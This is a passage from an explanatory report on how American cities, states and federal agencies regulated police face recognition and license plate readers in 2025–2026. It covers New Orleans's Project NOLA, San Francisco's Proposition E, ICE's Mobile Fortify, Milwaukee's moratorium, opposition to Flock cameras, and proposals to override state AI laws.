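Lagarde said he had been open about the technology from the start. According to him, police cannot search the system directly and must supply a case number with each request, and any host who loses trust in Project NOLA can unplug the camera. That last safeguard gives control to the bar owner, who wants the camera, but not to the people it scans. His descriptions of the watch list vary. He told WDSU that the system scanned only for people with felony warrants, but told NPR that he had put some of the roughly 250 people there on his own initiative because they seemed to be involved in serious crime. The ACLU said the list drew on tens of thousands of mugshots. Project NOLA is private and therefore exempt from public records law, so outsiders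 cannot check these accounts.

Defenders argued that the program was legal. Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, said the ordinance allowed police to use a match if they had not requested it and did not control the system. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbor who sees a crime through her window. These arguments might apply to an unexpected tip, but officers had signed up for the alerts, and the system, unlike a neighbor, compared every passing face with a list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" because private surveillance can get around the warrant requirements that apply to police.

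### The ordinance that would have legalized live use

Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the law. Eugene Green, who had sponsored the 2022 reversal, and Oliver Thomas, who had voted for it, proposed an ordinance that would have made New Orleans the first American city to formally authorize live face recognition. French (2025) reports in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that police could have used it to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. They could have run their own system or signed a contract with Project NOLA. Schirm reports that a supervisor would have had to approve each use, and that police would have had to tell the council the officer's name, the suspect's race and the software used.

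The draft also barred police from using the system for immigration enforcement, but only if that was the "sole purpose", according to *Big Brother in the Big Easy*, a leaflet from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The association added that police could have scanned faces across the whole city, whereas Project NOLA concentrated on the French Quarter, and that instant alerts left no time for the manual checks the council had required in 2022.

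Louisiana's Act 399 further weakened the immigration clause by making it a felony, from August 1, 2025, for local officials to refuse formal requests for cooperation from federal immigration agencies. A federal court order still protected the city's police, but the city was asking a court to end the order. JP Morrell, who had voted against the 2022 reversal, said he would vote no because the state could jail officers for obeying the city's limits.

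The council postponed the vote several times. On August 21, Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance, and his campaign said it needed more study, including of the new state law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The legislature had passed that law, Act 399, to make cities cooperate on immigration, but the act also made the council less willing to authorize live face recognition, because members could no longer promise residents that limits on its use would hold.

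### Emails from after the pause

The withdrawal left the 2022 rules in force, but some officers kept using Project NOLA. Matthew Wollenweber, a computer security engineer, obtained thousands of pages of police records and shared his findings with the ACLU. In April 2026 Stanley reported that officers were still emailing photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months after the pause, so he could locate suspects. One officer asked for video of a man carrying a particular bag before a robbery. The suspects were sometimes already in custody, so police were using the system to trace their past movements.

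On November 5, Lagarde wrote to a detective that he had reactivated her account, that Kirkpatrick had visited his office the day before, and that he expected to restore the department's access soon. Wollenweber said the records showed that the department had never ordered officers to stop. He also found that Project NOLA's staff shared passwords and sent videos of suspects through online folders that anyone could open.

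Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers. The department dismissed it, saying that sending photographs to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. Police had reasoned the same way in 2020, when they justified years of denials by saying that the state owned the software, according to The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*.

Stanley's conclusion that the practice continued into 2026 is a reasonable inference, but the emails end in November 2025. Lagarde told NPR in December 2025 that he still sent the department "unsolicited" tips about people it was looking for. He also still sent alerts to the State Police and federal agencies, which the council has no power to stop.

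### Searches by other police departments

Police in cities with outright bans could ask a neighboring department to run searches instead of relying on a private partner. MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that officers in Austin received results from at least 13 face searches after the city's 2020 ban. Police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north, ran the searches with Clearview AI. Austin officers explicitly asked for at least six of them. One detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to a Leander officer who could run searches.

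Clearview prohibited customers from sharing their access, and in 2023 its chief executive said the company would make results harder to export. The Leander officer apparently pasted images into emails instead. Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and would review them.

In 2020 and 2021, two San Francisco officers asked other agencies for face recognition searches five times. Four requests went to a regional intelligence center or the state's network of such centers, and one went to the police in neighboring Daly City. None produced a match. A police spokesman conceded that the requests violated the city's ban, and did not argue that the supervisors' 2019 rewording exempted searches on other agencies' computers.

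Police can also get face recognition results without requesting a search. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said officers commonly sent other agencies flyers with suspects' photographs, knowing that some would run a search. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In at least one documented case, in 2020, the regional center answered a police bulletin with a name it had found through face recognition. Its director said his analysts run a search whenever an identification request comes in. San Francisco police said officers had already recognized the man.

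Some bans permitted this kind of help. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still use face recognition results from others. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempted databases run by other governments, and Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, called it "window dressing". In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief said her officers could use matches from other agencies and from businesses, but an ACLU lawyer said the ordinance forbade both.

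### San Francisco's Proposition E

On March 5, 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E by 54 to 46 percent. Mayor London Breed, who had let the 2019 ordinance become law without her signature, sponsored the measure. The campaign raised more than $1.4 million, and the technology executive Chris Larsen was a major donor, according to Mission Local (2024), a local news site. Most of the public debate concerned police car chases and the powers of the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department.

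The measure exempted some police equipment from the ordinance that contains the face recognition ban, but it did not change the ban's wording.

| Police technology | Under the 2019 ordinance | Since April 2024 | Does the face recognition ban still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition software | Banned | Banned | Yes |
| Drones | Supervisors' approval first | Exempt from the ordinance | No |
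| Public safety cameras | Police Commission hearing first | Police chief decides after a community meeting | Unclear |
| Other surveillance tools | Supervisors' approval first | Police may use a tool for a year before submitting a policy | Yes |

*Implementation of Proposition E* (Cabrera, 2024), a memo from the city attorney's office, states that police drones used in vehicle chases are exempt from the ordinance, "including the prohibition on use of facial recognition technology". The measure's text gives the same exemption to drones used in active criminal investigations.

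It is less clear whether Proposition E lets police use face recognition on street cameras. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reports that the official ballot description said police could install cameras "including those with facial recognition technology". Cabrera wrote only that the cameras could skip the approval process. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter of the San Francisco Administrative Code, so opponents can argue that it still covers cameras.

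Under the 2019 ordinance, police could not use other new tools until the supervisors voted for them. Proposition E lets police use such a tool for a year without a vote, and keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote against it. Police cannot try out face recognition software this way, because the ban overrides the approval rules.

In December 2024 the supervisors voted 10 to 0 for a further revision sponsored by Aaron Peskin, who had written the 2019 ordinance. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), departments report every two years instead of every year and no longer have to list the outside agencies with which they share data. But they must now describe each violation of their policies, with its date and place.

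The drone exemption matters because the police use drones often. They reported about 1,122 deployments in 2025, some for patrols, according to critics' 2026 *Letter Opposing DGO 10.12*. The critics calculated that the policy the supervisors had approved allowed only about 350. The supervisors unanimously accepted the police report disclosing these deployments. In July 2026 they were due to consider a bill that would further reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to Bultman's *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (2026).

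### Which enforcement rules worked

| Place | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Regular reports to the council | Police left out the live alerts, and a newspaper exposed them |
| San Francisco | Public reports, including on matches police did not request | Police disclosed five illegal requests, and the city imposed no penalty on the department |
| Austin | Ban on using results from others | Officers received at least 13, and records requests and leaks exposed them |
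| Houlton, Maine | Right to seek a court order | Residents prepared to sue, and the town removed its cameras |

San Francisco's reporting rule worked better than the one in New Orleans, perhaps because of its wording. San Francisco requires departments to log even matches they receive by accident, so officers do not have to decide whether they "used" the software. New Orleans police made that decision themselves and concluded they had nothing to report. An auditor would have had little to check, because the department kept no records of the alerts.

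A right to sue helps most against equipment that is still running. Residents of Houlton, for example, could demand the removal of cameras they could see. A court order, the only remedy in San Francisco, does little about a search that ended years ago. Damages, which are available in Portland, Maine, help only people who learn of the search. MacMillan found that investigators rarely mention face recognition in police reports and that prosecutors in most places need not disclose it. Montana's and Maryland's rules on notice to defendants would therefore make other remedies more useful to people who face charges.

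Police in Austin and San Francisco still asked outside agencies to run searches, although both cities' stricter laws also banned information obtained from face recognition. A city cannot make a neighboring department refuse or record a request, but a state can set rules for both, as Maine did by routing requests through two state agencies that keep public logs. States cannot control what federal agencies offer local officers, however. In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described federal plans to issue local officers the software that immigration agents use.

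Police work with private partners is a separate gap in these laws. Portland, Oregon, prohibits businesses open to the public from using face recognition, which would cover a camera inside a bar. It is less clear whether such a ban covers a street-facing camera on the bar's outside wall, where Project NOLA put many of its cameras.

### Whether the coalitions stayed organized

In New Orleans, the groups behind the 2020 ban defended what remained of it. Eye on Surveillance, which had helped write the ban, and the ACLU of Louisiana fought the 2025 ordinance alongside immigrant groups. Agaro of EPIC urged the council to restore the original ban. But Jason Williams, who had sponsored the ban and was now district attorney, defended Project NOLA.

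On August 19, 2025, two days before Thomas withdrew the ordinance, the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, also urged the city to abandon it. The firm argued in *Public Interest Law Firm Calls on New Orleans City Council to Reject* (2025) that tracking people's movements without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Thomas's campaign mentioned immigration law, not warrants, so the firm's letter may have had little effect. Still, the ACLU and a libertarian group had opposed the same bill, whereas few groups on the right had joined the opposition in Virginia in 2022.

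This alliance could stop an ordinance but could not make police follow the existing one. For that, New Orleans depended on journalists and on one resident who kept requesting records. The council has since grown more cautious about surveillance. In August 2026 it voted unanimously for quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026), although police had already left live alerts out of similar reports. A month later the city refused money from a $300 million federal program for high-tech policing, Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No."*

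San Francisco's coalition also returned to oppose Proposition E in 2024, but it lost. The ACLU of Northern California called the measure "dangerous and misleading", and the libertarian magazine *Reason* criticized it. The coalition had needed to persuade six supervisors in 2019, but this time it needed a majority of about 223,000 voters, against a well-funded campaign and a mayor who had made the measure part of her message on crime.

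Eight of the eleven supervisors must now agree to end the exemptions for drones and cameras, but from January 1, 2027, six will be enough. Only voters can change the one-year rule for other tools. The vote to accept the police department's drone report suggests that the coalition would struggle to get even six votes.

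## 2025 to 2026: Immigration enforcement, license plate readers and new opponents of surveillance

While New Orleans police were receiving live alerts from a private camera network, federal immigration agents began using a phone app to identify people on the street. City and state bans on face recognition do not apply to federal agents, so opponents turned to the courts and Congress. Fear of immigration raids also began to shape debates about local police. In 2026, license plate readers drew opposition from Republican governors and sheriffs, few of whom had campaigned against face recognition.

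### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they suspect are not citizens, according to *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026). An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs for a match. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, reported that it could search about 200 million images.

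Unlike a detective with a photo from a crime scene, an agent with Mobile Fortify starts with a person on the sidewalk, who may have committed no crime. The size of the database also makes errors more likely. At a false match rate of one in a million, the expected number of wrong faces in each search is

200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 200

A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would also miss more people who are in the database. ICE also seems to give its agents more freedom to act on a match than FBI policy gives police. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told the committee an agent could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate.

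#### The Illinois lawsuit

Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, on January 12, 2026. Kwame Raoul, the state's Democratic attorney general, accused agents of acting as "occupiers rather than officers of the law" (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Files Lawsuit Against Trump Administration*, 2026). The complaint challenges biometric scanning, roving patrols and other tactics that agents had used around Chicago since September 2025.

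Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* summarizes the evidence in Illinois's lawsuit. In one encounter, an agent asked another, "Can you do facial?" and pointed a phone at a teenager who had no ID. In another, agents ordered a man to take off his hat for a photograph although he told them he was American. DHS keeps the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Illinois argues that this amounts to a national registry of faces that requires neither a warrant nor consent.

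The complaint about a registry might have appealed to conservatives who distrust federal databases. But the plaintiffs also made a request that few Republicans could support. They asked the court to bar CBP from civil immigration enforcement in Illinois unless Congress authorizes it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois, Chicago Sue Over ‘Menacing’ Immigration Tactics*.

DHS called the suit baseless. Its spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, said it was astounding that "the Left can miraculously rediscover the Tenth Amendment", which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. Her remark points to a weakness in the alliance between the ACLU and the Tenth Amendment Center, since each party tends to invoke the amendment when the other holds the White House.

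Federal use may also spread to local police. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes a plan to give ICE's software to thousands of officers. A city's ban would still bind its own police, but some officers in Austin and San Francisco had already evaded their cities' bans.

### Two bills about federal face scans

On February 5, 2026, Democrats in Congress introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would bar ICE and CBP from acquiring or using face recognition and other biometric identification systems and require them to delete the data they had collected. Individuals and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties for violations.

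*Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) lists five Senate sponsors: Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley, Ron Wyden, Angela Alsobrooks and Bernie Sanders. All are Democrats except Sanders, an independent. Jayapal, the House sponsor, is also a Democrat. The eight endorsing groups include the ACLU, EFF and EPIC, but no conservative or libertarian organization.

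The bill is much narrower than the federal moratorium bill, which most of the same sponsors had introduced earlier. It covers two agencies and does not use grants to steer local police, but still no Republicans signed on. Wyden called the agents "Trump's handpicked militia", so a Republican who supported the bill would have seemed to agree with an attack on the president's main policy.

The Traveler Privacy Protection Act has Republican sponsors. Merkley leads it with John Kennedy of Louisiana, and Roger Marshall of Kansas is among the other Republicans who have backed it. The bill concerns the face scans that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another DHS agency, uses to check airport passengers against their IDs. The 2023 version would have ended the scans unless Congress expressly authorized them. The milder 2025 version would guarantee passengers the right to decline a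 scan, limit how long TSA keeps their images and bar the agency from using its cameras to track people.

| | ICE Out of Our Faces Act | Traveler Privacy Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | ICE and CBP | TSA |
| People scanned | Those whom agents suspect of not being citizens | Airline passengers |
| Main rule | Ban, with deletion of stored data | A right to decline, with limits on storage and tracking |
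| Lead senators | Markey, Merkley and Wyden, all Democrats | Merkley, a Democrat, and Kennedy, a Republican |

Merkley found Republican partners for a bill on face recognition in airports but none for a bill on its use by immigration agents, although both bills concern the same department. The airport bill's milder terms explain part of the difference. But Kennedy and Marshall had also supported the stricter 2023 version, so whom the government scans seems to matter more. Many Republican voters fly, and few expect an ICE agent to stop them.

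The cross-party coalition has not passed the airport bill either. In May 2024, 14 senators from both parties unsuccessfully asked their leaders to restrict the scans in a law renewing the Federal Aviation Administration's authority. In July 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, scheduled a vote on the bill, then took it off the agenda after airlines and travel companies objected. Both bills will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

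### Milwaukee

In Milwaukee, federal immigration enforcement became part of an argument about local police, and the police gave up face recognition, at least for a time. The dispute became public in April 2025, when the department told the city's Fire and Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, that it wanted a contract with Biometrica, a data company. Biometrica would provide face recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs, more than four for each of the city's roughly 560,000 residents. The police also admitted that for two or three years they had been asking other departments to run searches for them, according to Morales and Gutierrez in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*.

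In May, 11 of the 15 Common Council (city council) members wrote to Police Chief Jeffrey Norman to oppose the technology, and the city's Equal Rights Commission voted unanimously against it.

The ACLU of Wisconsin asked the Milwaukee police for records. Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* reports that the department took five months to answer and then said it did not track its requests for searches. A search for "facial recognition" in city email found 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025. The ACLU narrowed its request to 16 cases that police had chosen to show city officials how useful the software was. The police reports in several of those cases did not mention face recognition. In November the group learned that police had used neighboring departments' systems in 18 investigations.

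#### The February hearing

More than 60 residents came to the commission's meeting on February 5, 2026, which lasted about five hours. Many talked about the federal government. In an immigration crackdown in Minnesota, agents had arrested thousands of people and killed two, and online videos showed agents photographing protesters. Speakers warned that Milwaukee could not stop federal agencies from obtaining any data its police collected. Paul Smith, a member of the Oneida Nation who sits on the Equal Rights Commission, said he and his relatives had to carry two forms of ID at all times.

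Others raised older objections. Nadiyah Johnson, who runs a local technology organization, cited the software's higher error rates for Black people. Taleavia Cole described how police in neighboring Wauwatosa had put her on what officers called a "target list" after she protested the killing of her brother.

Late in the evening, Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether police were still using the technology. Inspector Paul Lough said they were, "as needed". The department was still drafting a policy, and Norman said he was "slow walking" it to gather opinions. Bree Spencer, the commission's vice chair, said she had not known searches were continuing and now trusted the department less.

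The next day Norman announced a moratorium. The department stopped all use of face recognition, including through other agencies, and suspended its plan to acquire software until it had finished a policy. It said it still considered the technology useful but understood the public concern, "particularly in light of national circumstances". The police union said it was "deeply concerned and disappointed". The county sheriff, Denita Ball, who had signed a letter of intent with Biometrica, also withdrew. That spring, Morales and Gutierrez reported that neither department had changed its position.

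Immigration enforcement probably made the moratorium more likely, but it was not the only cause. Eleven council members had opposed the Biometrica deal nine months earlier, before the crackdown in Minnesota. Lough's answer also shifted the debate from a future purchase to whether police had been candid. Boston's and New Orleans's bans had followed similar arguments about race and secrecy in 2020. In Milwaukee, a new fear that local photographs would end up with federal agencies brought the immigrant rights group Voces de la Frontera together with Black organizers and the Milwaukee Turners, the city's oldest civic group. No conservative group seems to have joined them.

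#### Act 12

The commission could not have imposed the moratorium itself. Wisconsin's Act 12 of 2023 let Milwaukee raise a sales tax to avoid a budget crisis, and in return the Republican legislature transferred the commission's power over police policy to the chief. Tony Evers, the Democratic governor, signed the law. The Common Council can suspend or change a chief's policy only by a two-thirds vote, or 10 of its 15 members.

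Eleven council members had signed the letter against face recognition, enough to win a vote if all of them voted that way, but opponents had not used those votes by the time of the hearing. One difficulty was that the department had no written policy for the council to change. Another was that signing a letter is politically easier than voting to overrule the police.

The moratorium therefore depends on Norman, who told the commission that police would almost inevitably use the technology one day. A new chief could also lift it. San Francisco's ban, by contrast, remains in force unless the supervisors or the voters change it. Act 12 raised the number of votes Milwaukee needed to restrict face recognition, without mentioning the technology or forbidding restrictions. This is a less visible way for a state to limit a city than preemption.

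### License plate readers

At the Milwaukee hearing, residents also complained about license plate readers, cameras that log each passing vehicle's plate, with the time and place, in a searchable database. By late 2026 these cameras had provoked much more opposition than face recognition had, and many of the opponents were Republicans.

Most American police buy their license plate readers from Flock Safety, a private company. Its software also records each vehicle's make, model, color and details such as dents and bumper stickers, so police can search for a car without knowing its plate. Flock says about 7,000 police agencies use 120,000 of its cameras and other devices (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Agencies that join its national lookup can search one another's records without a warrant.

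A license plate reader resembles live face recognition more than an investigative search, because it records everyone who passes. Police can also use the stored records to reconstruct where a car went last week, even if nobody suspected the driver at the time.

#### Texas stops paying

On August 28, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, a brand of automated license plate reader (ALPR), according to EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026). At the time, the Texas Tribune was about to publish an investigation into how the state had paid for the cameras.

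In 2023 the Texas legislature unanimously added $1 a year to car insurance bills to fight the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that contain valuable metals. A small state agency, with a board mostly appointed by Governor Greg Abbott, then spent at least $30 million of the proceeds on at least 3,200 Flock cameras, about a quarter of the estimated 13,000 in the state. The bill's sponsors from both parties said that nobody had mentioned cameras when they passed it.

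The agency's chairman, Miguel Rodriguez, who is also Laredo's police chief, argued that such thieves work quickly and that their vehicle is often the only lead. The agency reported that police made 62,000 searches in 2025 and cleared about 1,660 converter cases. That is about 37 searches per cleared case, but the figures do not show how many cases police would have solved without the searches.

Once the cameras were up, police searched them for many other reasons. The Texas Department of Public Safety ran a network of at least 940 cameras, and The Texas Tribune found that agencies searched it about 615,000 times in June 2026. Nearly half of the searches came from outside Texas. More than 58,000 concerned traffic offenses, and 111 listed reasons connected with immigration. The department said it required agencies to sign an agreement, but 3,075 agencies had searched the network and only 206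 Texas agencies had signed. After the Tribune asked about this, the department said it would shut out agencies that had not signed.

Abbott's order did not remove these cameras. The state police paused new installations but kept using the cameras they had. EFF noted that cities and counties could still pay for cameras with local, federal or private money, and Abbott said he would leave the decision to them. Dallas police soon responded to the order by saying they would turn off 321 cameras that state grants had paid for, and El Paso said it would stop using all 150 of its own. On October 13 the state comptroller, Don Huffines, also a Republican, barred the use of state grants for Flock cameras and other plate trackers (Rains, 2026, *Texas bans use of state grant money for Flock cameras*).

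A Texas city that cancels its own camera contract cannot keep the state from monitoring its main roads. In April 2026, Rodriguez suggested that the state police put cameras on state-owned land beside roads in cities that refused them, adding that "there's nothing that they can tell us".

#### Florida removes cameras from state roads

Three days after Abbott's order, Florida's Department of Transportation revoked every permit for license plate readers beside state highways and gave police 30 days to remove them. The department cited misuse and privacy concerns and said it was acting to "preserve Floridians' sovereignty and quality of life". The decision affected about 700 cameras, according to 352today (2026).

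Republican Governor Ron DeSantis explained the decision by saying that if people want to drive to a Buc-ee's, a chain of large gas stations, "it's really none of the government's damn business" (Fox Business' *None of the government's damn business*). He also warned that companies could build a "dossier" on people's movements.

FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis bans license plate readers on state roads* reports that DeSantis and his cabinet had approved about $4.6 million since September 2025 for roughly 440 license plate readers, as part of a program to help local police work with ICE. St. Johns County had proposed keeping the records for up to a year so that investigators could work out where drivers lived and worked. DeSantis objected to much the same kind of record a year after approving the grants.

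Some sheriffs went further than the state required. T.K. Waters, the elected Republican sheriff of Jacksonville, stopped using license plate readers throughout Duval County and said it was his duty to listen to citizens' concerns (Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's *JSO Discontinues Use of License Plate Readers* (2026)). The sheriff of Bradford County called the cameras useful but took his down because residents were uneasy. Sheriff Robert McCallum of Levy County complied but defended the technology, saying it had helped catch a murder suspect and had identified a fleeing gunman within four minutes. He also said his office had never used Flock.

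The order does not cover cameras on city streets, county roads or private property. It does not depend on the legislature, because state law, as published by the Florida Senate, lets police put license plate readers beside state highways "at the discretion of the Department of Transportation". The department could end the permits with a memo, and could restore them the same way under a later governor.

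#### City councils

Campaigners were winning in city councils before the governors acted. The Texas Tribune counted almost 100 local governments that had ended Flock contracts, and EFF cited an estimate that three local governments a day were halting theirs in August.

In Arizona, opposition to license plate readers came from places with very different politics. Buchanan's *Tempe weighs first-of-its-kind municipal ALPR camera ban* (2026) reported that the proposed ban in Tempe, a college town that leans Democratic, faced "an uphill battle" on the council in late September. Three weeks later the council made Tempe the first city in the state to ban its agencies from using license plate readers. The State Press' *Tempe passes Arizona's first ALPR ban, citing privacy concerns* (2026) credits a coalition of organizations that had campaigned for the ban.

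On November 17, Fountain Hills, a small town where most voters are Republicans, passed its own ban on license plate readers by 5 to 2. Rossmann (2026) reports in *Fountain Hills Passes Sweeping Ban on License Plate Readers* that the ordinance bars the town from buying, leasing or funding the cameras. Its sponsor, Allen Skillicorn, is a former Republican state legislator from Illinois. On December 1, neighboring Scottsdale chose to restrict the cameras rather than ban them.

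San Diego gave up a license plate reader system that its police were using. The city had fought over surveillance for years, beginning with a $30 million plan a decade ago to put cameras in streetlights, and its surveillance approval ordinance covered license plate readers. In October 2026 Councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the Flock contract, which gave the contract's opponents a council majority (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*).

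The San Diego City Council voted 7 to 0 on November 16 to end its Flock contract and turn off the cameras. Several members had changed sides around the time it emerged that an officer might have used the system to track a victim of domestic violence (NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026)). The vote exceeded the six needed to override a veto by the mayor, Todd Gloria. All nine council members were Democrats, so the vote shows how fast opinion moved within that party but not whether Republicans' views changed.

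#### Colorado's warrant bill

Colorado's legislature had already considered a bipartisan bill on license plate readers, SB26-070, sponsored by Senators Judy Amabile, a Democrat, and Lynda Zamora Wilson, a Republican. The bill would have required a warrant before officials could look up where a vehicle had been, much as Montana's law did for face recognition. It would also have limited the sharing of those records.

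The sponsors dropped the bill for the year on April 29, 2026, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported it. Democrats controlled both chambers, so Republican opposition alone cannot explain the failure. The comparison with Montana suggests that police reliance on the technology was another reason. Montana's police hardly used face recognition, while Colorado's police routinely used license plate readers and would have needed warrants for much of that work.

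The Institute for Justice had a broader campaign under way. It also sued San Jose, California, that month over nearly 500 license plate readers.

### Why drivers' data drew in conservatives

License plate readers affect many more people than face recognition searches do, and unlike the searches, they can be seen on the street. Hannah Foust, who founded a group against the cameras in Carrollton, a suburb of Dallas, noticed one on her children's route to school and then another outside her recreation center, which is also her polling place. The best-known victims of face recognition are Black people whom police wrongly arrested, so a white suburban voter could think it was a problem only for other people.

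The abuses are also easier to understand. The Institute for Justice found at least 14 cases in which officers had used license plate readers to follow partners, former partners or strangers who attracted them. In August a Texas grand jury indicted a Lufkin officer on 100 counts of misusing official information, and Abbott mentioned the case on the radio the day he announced his order. Small-government conservatives usually complain about misuse of power, and an officer stalking his former girlfriend fits that complaint better than a false match, which calls for better software.

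Republicans' other arguments against license plate readers resemble ones they had made about face recognition. Mitch Little, a Republican in the Texas House, said the amount of information the cameras collected violated the Fourth Amendment, and he objected to police in distant towns seeing where his constituents drive. Brian Harrison, another Republican, was angry that officials had bought the cameras without the legislature's approval. Jim Jordan had made the same objection to the FBI's face searches in 2019.

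#### The party record

The votes do not show that a party with little interest in restricting face recognition came to support restrictions on license plate readers.

| Measure | Technology | Republican role | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's warrant rule, 2023 | Face recognition | Lead sponsor and most cosponsors | House Republicans 53–15 in favor on the final vote |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act, 2026 | Face recognition | None | None |
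| Traveler Privacy Protection Act, 2025 | Face recognition | One of two lead senators | None |
| Colorado SB26-070, 2026 | License plate readers | One of two lead senators | Sponsors dropped it |
| Texas spending ban, 2026 | License plate readers | Governor's order | None |
| Florida removal order, 2026 | License plate readers | Governor's administration | None |
| Fountain Hills ban, 2026 | License plate readers | Sponsor is a former Republican legislator | 5–2, with no party labels |
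| San Diego contract, 2026 | License plate readers | None on the council | 7–0, all Democrats |

Montana's Republicans cast far more recorded votes to limit face recognition than Republicans in Texas or Florida cast against license plate readers in 2026, because the governors of Texas and Florida acted alone. Harrison filed bills in 2023 and 2025 to require a warrant for plate data, but neither became law. In August he said he was "shocked and dismayed" by how few Republicans had spoken out.

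Opposition to face recognition had attracted conservative state legislators with an interest in privacy, mostly in places where police rarely used the technology. License plate readers drew opposition from conservative governors, sheriffs and a town council, some of whom gave up equipment that police were using. Waters turned off a countywide system that he could have kept on local roads. Few police departments that relied on face recognition have done anything similar without a court settlement, a council vote or a scandal.

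Elections may explain some of this. Abbott acted while his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was running advertisements about the cameras, and she accused him of pretending "to pump the brakes right before an election" (FOX 7 Austin's *Abbott pauses state funding as Texas cities ditch Flock cameras*). Even so, he evidently thought Texans disliked the cameras enough to affect how they voted. By contrast, the Virginia legislators who replaced the face recognition ban in 2022 had little reason to fear the voters.

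The new allies also disagree about immigration. San Diego's campaigners included PANA, a group that organizes refugees, and many opponents on the left fear that ICE will use the cameras to find people. Florida had bought cameras for that purpose, and DeSantis has not given up the immigration program that paid for them. Hinojosa, a Democrat, would accept the cameras for border security, while EFF wants to end the mass collection of drivers' locations altogether. These groups can cancel a contract together without settling this disagreement, but a statute would have to specify which agencies may search the records and for what purposes.

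In its letter to New Orleans about live face recognition, the Institute for Justice extended its argument about license plates to faces. Conservatives who object to license plate readers may also object if police begin to scan every passing face as they now scan every passing plate. They have been less likely to object when police use face recognition to identify one robber from one photograph.

Harrison and Little plan to introduce bills to ban license plate readers when the Texas legislature meets in January 2027. Republicans control both chambers, so members who kept quiet in August may have to vote on cameras that police in their districts use every day.

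## 2025 to 2026: Attempts in Congress and the White House to override state AI laws

City bans and state laws on police face recognition last only as long as higher governments allow them. Since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, have proposed overriding some state AI laws. None of the proposals mentioned face recognition, but because it is a form of AI, a broadly worded override could still have voided limits on police use.

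| Measure | What it would override | Effect on limits on police face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years | Probably blocked many of them, except those with criminal penalties |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Much the same laws, in states that took certain federal money | Similar, without the exception for criminal penalties |
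| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing directly; it threatens lawsuits and loss of grants | Possible but unlikely |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | State and local laws on developing AI models, for three years | None |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some state laws, in wording the company promised to rewrite | Unclear |
| Three proposals pending in December 2026 | No state law that is stronger than the federal one | None |

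### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the first proposed override into the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The override would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The Transparency Coalition, which opposed the measure, reprints the text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

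Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, everything in such a bill must concern spending or revenue. The House therefore attached the moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department to buy commercial AI and modernize its computers.

#### How the clauses applied to the police

The definitions fit face recognition closely. They defined an automated decision system as any process derived from machine learning that issued "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" to influence or replace a human decision. An investigative face recognition search, which returns a ranked list of candidates, would almost certainly have qualified. The term "political subdivision" covered cities and counties, so Boston's ordinance was as vulnerable as Maine's statute.

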